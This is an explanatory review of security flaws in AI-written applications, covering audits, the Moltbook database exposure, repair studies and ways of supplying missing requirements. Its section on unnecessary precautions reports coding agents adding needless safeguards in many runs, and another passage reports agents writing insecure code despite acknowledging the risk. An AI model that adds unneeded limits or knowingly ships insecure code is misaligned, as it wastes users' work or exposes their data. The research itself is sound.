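*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) measured how often such flaws reach the public. In *vibe coding*, a user describes an application in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications made with Claude Code or with Lovable, a platform that generates websites. They included an application only if AI had written its first version and at least 90% of both its saved changes and its lines of code. They audited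 a random sample of 200 from 984 web applications that were online.

Two AI agents each audited every application under two sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates, the researchers used another agent to try a harmless version of each attack on the live site. Two authors then reviewed every remaining report and accepted it only if both judged the flaw exploitable, which left 1,186 flaws. Two outside researchers also audited 20 applications independently and found no flaws that the process had missed.

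Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one flaw. The most common kind was missing or incomplete authorization, with 339 flaws across 64% of the applications. This category includes pages with no check at all, as well as the missing ownership check.

The study has no comparison group of human-written applications. It lists a figure of 3.74% for the same category from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks web security risks, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the scope and methods differ so much. Yang and colleagues' search is a slightly better guide. They found exploitable access-control flaws in 44 of 57 popular projects (77%), including Gitea, Grafana and Strapi, which all predate coding agents. Those projects are larger and Yang and colleagues looked only for this kind of flaw, so 77% against 64% doesn't show that people do worse, but it suggests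 that a determined search of software written by people would find a rate far above 3.74%.

Deng and colleagues also classified how each of the 1,186 flaws arose, including those unrelated to access control.

| Origin of the flaw | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary security rule that the request did not state | 658 | 55.5% |
| An insecure design chosen to get a demonstration working | 174 | 14.7% |
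| A protection added in one place but not in others | 110 | 9.3% |
| A bug fix that weakened security | 100 | 8.4% |
| A security step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
| Temporary code that nobody finished | 50 | 4.2% |
| An invented technical detail | 13 | 1.1% |
| An unsafe instruction from the user | 9 | 0.8% |

The first row is the best evidence that unstated requirements cause real flaws, but the researchers worked from the code, its history and its comments, and generally not from the users' conversations with the agent. Some of the 658 rules may therefore have been mentioned in a prompt that left no trace. Many are also general programming rules, such as hashing passwords, that require no knowledge of the application's field.

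The third row shows that an agent can think of a rule and still fail to apply it everywhere. In one application, the agent wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older routes open.

Deng and colleagues gave newer models 70 of the original tasks to see what affects these failures. For flaws that came from unstated rules, GPT-5.6 Terra reproduced the flaw in 24% of runs with a short, non-expert prompt. Adding that the code should be ready for production lowered the rate to 6%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 36%. The researchers suggest that detailed instructions made the agent follow the text more literally. Across all the models, prompts and kinds of flaw, 434 runs reproduced a flaw, and in 90 of them the agent wrote the insecure code despite explicitly acknowledging the risk.

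Another test found fewer ownership flaws than its designers had expected. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports that the security company Xint.io found 434 flaws in AI-written applications. Flaws that let users reach other people's data made up 11% of the flaws in small new applications and 28% of the flaws in one large application. Xint.io concludes that detailed access rules break down as an application grows. That is plausible, because every new page is another place to forget the access check. But the large application differed in more than size, since it was an older program that AI had converted and tried to make more secure.

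### Who left the door open

A real application can expose its users' data for at least three reasons: the model failed to infer a rule, the platform leaves data open by default, or the user chose an unsafe design.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes the best-documented case. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its founder had announced that AI wrote all of its code. On 31 January 2026, Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open. Wiz could read private messages, 35,000 email addresses, and 1.5 million tokens, each of which let its holder take over an agent's account. It could also edit other people's posts. Fortune (2026) reported that this didn't require a login.

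Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that lets a web page query a database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key is public by design, so protection has to come from *row-level security*, a set of database rules about which rows each person may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so anyone with the key could read or change any row.

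The platform's default clearly contributed, because without row-level rules anyone with the key has full access. Nothing in Wiz's account suggests that the founder wanted the data open, and Moltbook closed it within hours. The model's part is harder to judge because Wiz's account doesn't include its conversation with the founder. The model may have failed to account for who should read the tables, or its output may have included a recommendation to add the rules in a message that the founder skipped. The repair took four rounds over about three hours. After the first two, Wiz found that strangers could still edit posts, and after the third it found more exposed tables. Access rules have to cover every table and every action, so adding one doesn't show that the rest are in place.

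Websites generated by Lovable had a similar weakness. According to an official 2025 vulnerability record cited by Deng and colleagues, the sites' row-level rules were too weak to stop strangers from reading user data. One customer's choice can't explain a weakness that recurs across sites. More likely, the generator repeatedly left the rules incomplete on a database that needs them.

In their own audit, Deng and colleagues found a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information through broken access control. This is the real case closest to the clinic example, but they don't describe the missing rule in enough detail to determine the cause.

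The researchers found few clear cases of a user choosing the unsafe design. They traced nine flaws to a user's instructions, but they could identify such instructions only if they survived in the project's files or comments. In one project, the instructions told the agent to protect a secret key by shifting its letters along the alphabet, and the agent did so.

### Repair once somebody has found the flaw

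Models can repair most access-control flaws after someone describes them. Liu and colleagues tested this on 46 real flaws from six web applications, including OpenEMR, which clinics use to manage patient records. The models received a description of each flaw and how to exploit it. A repair counted only if it blocked the attack and still let legitimate users work.

Claude Code repaired 79% of the flaws and Codex 77%. Eight models that had to answer in a single turn averaged 38%, largely because more than a third of their patches had formatting errors and wouldn't apply. Letting the models correct those errors and open other files raised the average to 66%. The agents had no internet access during the test, but some of the official repairs had been public for years and may have been in the training data.

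Among patches that applied and compiled, 23% failed because the check enforced the wrong policy and 6% because it was in the wrong place. Failed patches were more often too permissive than too strict. The attack still worked after 588 patches that preserved normal use, while 169 patches stopped the attack but broke legitimate use.

Human developers made similar mistakes, and the official repairs for five of the 46 flaws failed at least one of the tests. In OpenEMR, a patient could open somebody else's appointment by changing a number in the request, the same flaw as in the clinic's portal. The developers' repair searched for the appointment in the patient's own list and used its position there as the yes-or-no answer to whether the patient could open it. The first position is 0, which the programming language PHP treats as "false", so the program could refuse patients access to the first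 appointment in their own list. The error stayed in OpenEMR for almost two years. Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided it by looking up the appointment's owner in the database and comparing that with the logged-in patient.

These results don't show that models would infer the ownership requirement on their own. A report that "a patient can open another patient's appointment" already contains that requirement, so the model only has to implement it.

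It also helps if the report points to a small part of the program. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) had models find and repair flaws in AI-written web applications, then tested the results for security and function. Repairs were most trustworthy when the model worked on a single file and least trustworthy on a whole project.

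## Ways to supply the missing requirements, and their costs

Models repair access-control flaws fairly well once somebody has found them, but a team would rather supply the missing requirement before the model writes the program. People can write the requirement themselves, a tool can infer it from the request, or an organisation can send its standing rules to the agent with every task. With each method, some of the added requirements are unneeded or stop the program from doing its job.

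### A form with a space for prohibitions

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether people fill in missing requirements when a form makes them try. The 72 participants had taken a course in requirements engineering, and each wrote one small Python program with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o. Half wrote a program to suggest free meeting times in a calendar, and half wrote one to check whether a set of requests fitted the available resources. The task descriptions were short and left rules unstated. For example, the calendar task mentioned "typical working hours" without giving the hours.

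Participants in the first group could start prompting immediately. The second group first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also had fields for invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid results. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

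| Specification | Tests failed, of 33 | Invariant tests failed (%) | Unsupported-assumption tests failed (%) | Edge-case tests failed (%) | Programs that passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 92.7 | 58.3 | 48.2 | 0 of 24 |
| Short template | 19.7 | 85.4 | 49.5 | 47.9 | 0 of 24 |
| Detailed template | 11.4 | 31.5 | 23.6 | 31.0 | 1 of 24 |

The short template barely helped, while the detailed one cut failures by 47%. The difference among the three groups was highly significant in a simple comparison. In an adjusted model, the detailed template still roughly halved failures, but the plausible reduction ranged from 7% to 76%, and the effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). Onagh and Nayebi randomly assigned people to groups balanced for experience, so the simple comparison is reasonable evidence that the detailed template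 helped, though the size of the benefit is much less certain.

It is also hard to tell which template field mattered. Programs did better when the specification contained invariants or prohibitions, and worse when it contained acceptance criteria. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that acceptance criteria appeared in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that these associations mostly reflect the difference between the groups, since only the detailed template had fields for invariants and prohibitions, and only the short one had a field for acceptance criteria.

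A form field for forbidden behaviour would help with the clinic's request, which mentions only what people should be able to do. A manager who would never mention unprompted that one patient must not read another's history could probably write it under that heading. But the experiment involved calendars, which everyone understands, so it doesn't show how well people fill in the form for a subject they don't know.

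The detailed group still failed a third of the tests. Its members included only 60% of the items from their specifications in their prompts, so the model never received the rest. The researchers also based some tests on rules they considered plausible, and a participant could reasonably have chosen others. A current model might need less of this help than GPT-4o did.

The template also changed how much people trusted the result. Participants without a specification overestimated their pass rate by 23 percentage points, and those with the detailed template underestimated theirs by 22. Underestimating is less harmful, because a developer who distrusts working code spends time checking it, while one who trusts broken code may release it.

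### Keeping the written rules current

Some teams now write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before a coding agent starts, a practice called spec-driven development. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) collects 40 practices for making expectations explicit in these documents. One team in the paper reportedly writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

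These documents need maintenance. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 public projects for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They found that implementation detail may help agents but makes a specification go out of date sooner. Practitioners mostly described comparing the specification with the code when they finished a change, and seldom afterwards. Even a later comparison would miss some problems. For example, if the clinic starts serving villages where households share a phone, texting a login code to the patient's number becomes unsafe, even though the software still matches its specification.

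Many teams also keep a file of standing instructions, often named AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files made agents take more steps and cost more. Files written by developers raised the success rate slightly and files written by models lowered it slightly, but neither difference was significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though it could not rule out a gain of up to about 10 or 15 points.

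Neither result rules out putting access rules in such a file. In the first study, agents generally followed the files' instructions, but the benchmark scored only whether the requested change worked, so an agent that added an audit log because the file required one would not have scored higher. The files in the second study mostly contained style guides and notes on architecture.

### Matching a description against known weaknesses

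RTL-Obliger, the tool that Yang and colleagues built for chip designs, infers the missing obligations from the functional description. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns the description into a graph. It labels each place that stores data by kind, by how long the data stays there and by how sensitive the data is, choosing from fixed lists. A register for an encryption key becomes "register, reusable, secret". The model labels each operation in the same way.
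2. An ordinary program compares the graph with patterns that Yang and colleagues wrote from the public catalogue of weaknesses. Each pattern describes the conditions for a weakness and the protection that should accompany them.
3. Where the conditions are present and the protection is absent, the program writes an obligation that names the unprotected registers.
4. A language model compares each obligation with the description and may reject it, but it cannot add new ones.
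5. The model writes a first version of the design from the description alone, then revises it to meet the remaining obligations.

The third step is a subtraction. Let W be the set of secret registers that the design writes to, and M the set of those that it also clears on completion. The program reports

U = W \ M

If the description mentions writing to a key register and a plaintext register but never mentions clearing them, both are in U.

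Yang and colleagues compared the tool with their own versions of two earlier methods, SecV and RESCUE. SecV finds guidance in a graph of hardware weaknesses, and RESCUE retrieves security guidelines and examples of safe code. The table gives the percentage of designs that passed each set of tests, averaged across five models.

| Method | Function | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecV | 55.0 | 60.6 | 49.6 |
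| RESCUE | 56.9 | 63.8 | 51.4 |
| RTL-Obliger | 71.9 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

The methods differ most in their functional test results. Without security guidance, the same models passed 76.3% of the functional tests. The pass rate was about four points lower with RTL-Obliger and about 20 points lower with the other methods. Writing the functional version first may partly explain RTL-Obliger's smaller drop, although removing that step didn't lower the functional score in a test on one model.

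Pattern matching mattered more. When Yang and colleagues removed it and had DeepSeek-v4-Pro propose the obligations itself, the share of designs that passed both sets of tests fell from 57.8% to 49.7%. The model evidently overlooked obligations that pattern matching finds. The tool used about 9,700 tokens per design, compared with 84,600 for an agent system that wrote security tests and debugged against them, and far fewer of the agent system's designs passed.

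These results come from favourable conditions. The patterns cover the benchmark's five families of weakness, and every design in it has an obligation missing from its description. The study therefore doesn't show how many obligations the tool would add to a module that needs none. Even here, the matching step missed the right weakness in 21% of the failed cases.

A similar tool could help the clinic. Its pattern might be a page that displays personal records with no condition linking the reader to the record. The model would have to label patient records as personal, which is probably easy. The tool could then detect that the condition is missing, but it couldn't determine whether the reader should have to be treating the patient, belong to a certain department, or meet some other condition.

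### Sending an organisation's rules with the task

Large organisations often already have a security manual, but getting an agent to use it is difficult. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Pedro Farinha connected agents to a database of security requirements. The agent submits the text of the task and a risk level. A selector matches words in the task to families of requirements, such as input checking, and returns those that apply at that risk level, but no code.

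Farinha tried this on 59 short Python tasks from the benchmark DualGauge and on the 28 web applications in BaxBench, generating one program per task in each condition. In the BaxBench run shown here, a separate agent chose the rules and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the programs.

| Result | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
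| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench: worked | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: worked and resisted attack | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

The security gain on DualGauge was large and statistically significant. Among working BaxBench programs, the share that resisted attack rose from 65% to 86%, but mostly because fewer programs worked. The number that both worked and resisted attack rose by only one. The combined score, which Farinha had chosen in advance as the main measure for DualGauge, did not improve significantly on either benchmark.

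A sensible requirement can make a program fail a benchmark test, as happened in one BaxBench task. The task was to build a service where people register and log in, and its specification gave the login request two fields, email and password. One of the supplied requirements was to reject unknown fields, and the program did. The benchmark's test sent a name along with the email and password, so the program rejected the login and failed the test. One of the security tests couldn't log in either, so the program got no security result.

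Whether that rule was unneeded depends on who uses the service. If existing apps send the extra field, rejecting their requests locks out real customers. Other tests seem plainly wrong, such as those that use five-character passwords. Farinha reran agent-written programs using test values that met published standards. In one web framework, programs with the rules had 20 successes, against 17 for those without. In another, each group had 19. Farinha chose these changes after seeing the results, so the rerun is better evidence of why programs failed than of how much the rules help.

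The rules also produced protections that no test checked for. Of the 28 BaxBench programs written with the rules, 16 limited how fast a client could send requests, and five locked an account after repeated failed logins. None of the programs written without the rules did either. Some of these protections may be valuable and others may be wasted effort, but the benchmark can't show which.

A rulebook supplies only the requirements that someone wrote into it. For one task, the database returned 41 requirements, but none concerned search patterns that an attacker can make extremely slow, so the program failed the test for them. The database's answers were also 45,000 to 76,000 characters long, and agents that received them directly usually read only part. Farinha wrote the manual behind the database, and no outside experts have reviewed its content.

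Other ways of retrieving security guidance have had a similar drawback. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested CodeGuarder, which gives a model explanations of vulnerabilities along with examples of flawed and repaired code. CodeGuarder made the generated code more secure, but losses in functionality largely cancelled that gain.

### Splitting an access rule into parts

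Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy translate access rules from sentences into code in steps. Their system first separates combined statements, so "nurses may read prescriptions but not alter them" becomes two rules. A model then extracts six parts from each rule: the decision (allow or deny), subject, action, resource, any condition and any purpose. The system compares these parts with the organisation's own list of valid roles, resources and fields, and a model writes the code using only names from that list.

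Conventional tools then compile the code and check its style, and the model gets up to three attempts to correct any errors. Further checks look for wording about ownership or status that the code omits. Finally, the system writes one test case that the rule should allow and one that it should refuse.

The full system turned 50.3% of 372 sentences into code that passed every check, compared with 15.3% for the same model given a single plain prompt. Most of the difference arose because the plain prompt produced code for only 77 sentences, while the full system did so for 206. On the 77 sentences that both handled, the pass rate was 90.9% for the full system and 74% for the plain prompt. The system builds its tests and code from the same six parts, so a condition the model overlooks in the sentence can be missing from both. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two for this reason.

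The condition and the purpose are blank in the clinic's request. The system stops only when the subject, the action or the resource is missing, so it would still write a rule that admits all staff.

It could also stop at a blank condition and prompt the clinic to say which staff may see which patients. Nobody has tested this change, and it might produce many pointless questions, because many legitimate rules have no condition. The code is also restricted to the organisation's own fields, so if the clinic's list has no field for who treats whom, the model can't write the rule even after the clinic has explained it.

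### Stating only what the model would miss

Yang, Shi and colleagues found that putting every requirement in the prompt works poorly when the list is long. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85% for GPT-4o, or almost three missed requirements out of 19, and to 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

A few requirements conflicted with each other, such as two rules about format. Compliance with many others fell even though they had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points when the prompt contained the longer list.

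The researchers therefore wrote two programs that search for a better prompt. The first repeatedly rewrites the prompt and measures how well the outputs meet every requirement on the list. Its best prompts grouped related requirements and put them in a more logical order. The second leaves the wording alone and decides which requirements to include. It represents a prompt as a row of ones and zeros, r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement i. It then looks for

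r* = arg max f(r)

where f(r) is the average share of requirements that the outputs meet, including those the prompt leaves out. Twenty requirements allow about a million combinations, so the program uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Each search could try only nine prompts.

On prompts that stated 19 requirements, the rewriting program raised Llama 3.3's compliance by 5.8 points on average and the selecting program by 3.8, which gives the reported mean of 4.8. The gains were uneven, and both programs added less than one point for travel advice. The selecting program also shortened the prompts by nearly half.

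Unstated requirements are the most likely to go unmet when the model changes, so the team would have to repeat the search after each update. Averaging also treats every requirement as equally important, so the program could drop a safety rule to gain two improvements in style. Yang, Shi and colleagues allow for other measures, and a clinic would need one that gives confidentiality far more weight than tone.

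### Precautions that nobody needs

Coding agents already take many precautions that serve no purpose. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,922 real sessions with coding agents and identified 44 situations in which an agent guarded against a risk unnecessarily. It turned these into 200 pairs of tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differ in one fact. For example, the project may show that calls to a function always run one at a time, so guarding against simultaneous calls is pointless. The fact only describes the situation, so the agent has to infer that it can skip the precaution.

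Eight models attempted the tasks in Claude Code and Codex. Agents took an unnecessary precaution in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and harness, even with the deciding fact available. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at avoiding unnecessary precautions. In a study with 20 developers, these precautions lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

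These percentages also count extra backups and repeated tests, which take time but leave nothing in the finished program, so they don't measure how often agents add unneeded requirements. They do show that telling every agent to be more careful is a poor remedy. The agent needs to know which risks are real in the project, and for the clinic, judging that takes much the same knowledge as inferring the missing safeguards. If one receptionist made all the bookings, protection against two patients taking the same slot at the same second would be wasted.

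### When an uncertain requirement pays

A designer who isn't sure whether the clinic needs a safeguard can compare the expected costs of adding it and leaving it out. Let q be the probability that somebody needs it, and L the loss if they do and it is missing. Let B be the cost of building it, and H the harm it does if nobody needs it, such as blocking legitimate work. Leaving it out costs qL on average, and adding it costs B + (1 − q)H. Adding it pays when

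qL > B + (1 − q)H

which is the same as

q > (B + H) / (L + H)

Suppose an audit log takes four hours to build and wastes another hour if nobody reads it. Without a log, finding out who leaked a record takes 200 hours. The designer should then add the log if the chance that the clinic needs it is above 5/201, or about 2.5%.

A rule that limits doctors to their own patients is different. In the practice with three doctors, suppose the rule takes ten hours to build. If the doctors cover for each other, the rule wastes 100 hours of their time through blocked records and telephone calls. If they need the rule and don't have it, the loss is 150 hours. The rule is therefore worth adding only if the probability that they need it is above 110/250, or 44%. A designer who puts the probability at 30% should leave the rule out, because the expected loss is 80 hours with it and 45 without it.

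Asking the doctors first takes less time than either choice, an expected three hours or so, because the designer then builds the rule only if the doctors need it. Adding every plausible safeguard is therefore reasonable when the safeguards are quick to build and harmless, like the log, but not when they restrict people's work.

The calculation leaves out the effect of a long list of requirements, where each addition to the prompt can make the model miss another. B should include that loss. The calculation also treats H as fixed, although a harmful rule may not last. If a rule stops a doctor from opening a record, the doctor complains the same morning and somebody removes it, while a missing ownership check can go unnoticed for years. A benchmark that requires a program to pass both functional and security tests counts a failure of either kind equally, which probably undervalues strict programs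 for a system that holds medical records.

### Who still has to know the domain

Estimating q requires knowledge of clinics. Each remedy also requires it, but at different stages and from different people. None of the studies tested the clinic's request, so the last column of the table is a judgement about how each method would handle it.

| Remedy | Who supplies the domain knowledge | Probable result for the clinic |
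|---|---|---|
| Detailed template | The person who fills it in | Finds the rule that patients see only their own records, if that person thinks of it |
| Matching against patterns | Whoever writes the patterns | Shows that nothing links staff to records, but not what the link should be |
| Delivered rules | The authors of the rulebook, and whoever sets the risk level | Adds the login and other general protections in the rulebook |
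| Splitting the access rule | The author of the sentence and of the list of valid fields | Writes a rule that admits all staff |
| Prompt optimisation | Whoever lists the requirements and writes a check for each | Improves compliance with the listed requirements, and adds none |

Another option is to give a model expert knowledge of how to do requirements work. In *iReDev*, Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025) built six agents with roles such as interviewer, analyst and reviewer, and gave them methods and lines of reasoning from professional books and past projects. On ten software systems, the resulting documents scored better than those from earlier tools. But interviewing methods don't include facts about a client's workplace, such as that nurses resign, and iReDev still relies on people to supply key information and confirm the results. The interview tool of Sivakumar and colleagues also relies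 on people. It infers unstated requirements but needs an expert to reject the ones that would save no time. Clarifying questions depend on the client's knowledge too.

General knowledge takes the least effort to supply, because one expert's work can serve many projects. A single pattern describing personal records that lack an ownership check works for clinics, banks and schools. Local knowledge can't spread to other projects until somebody discovers that it matters. After one village clinic finds that husbands can read their wives' test results on a shared phone, its designer can add "Do any of your patients share a phone?" to the template, and the next clinic will have to answer it before the agent writes any code.
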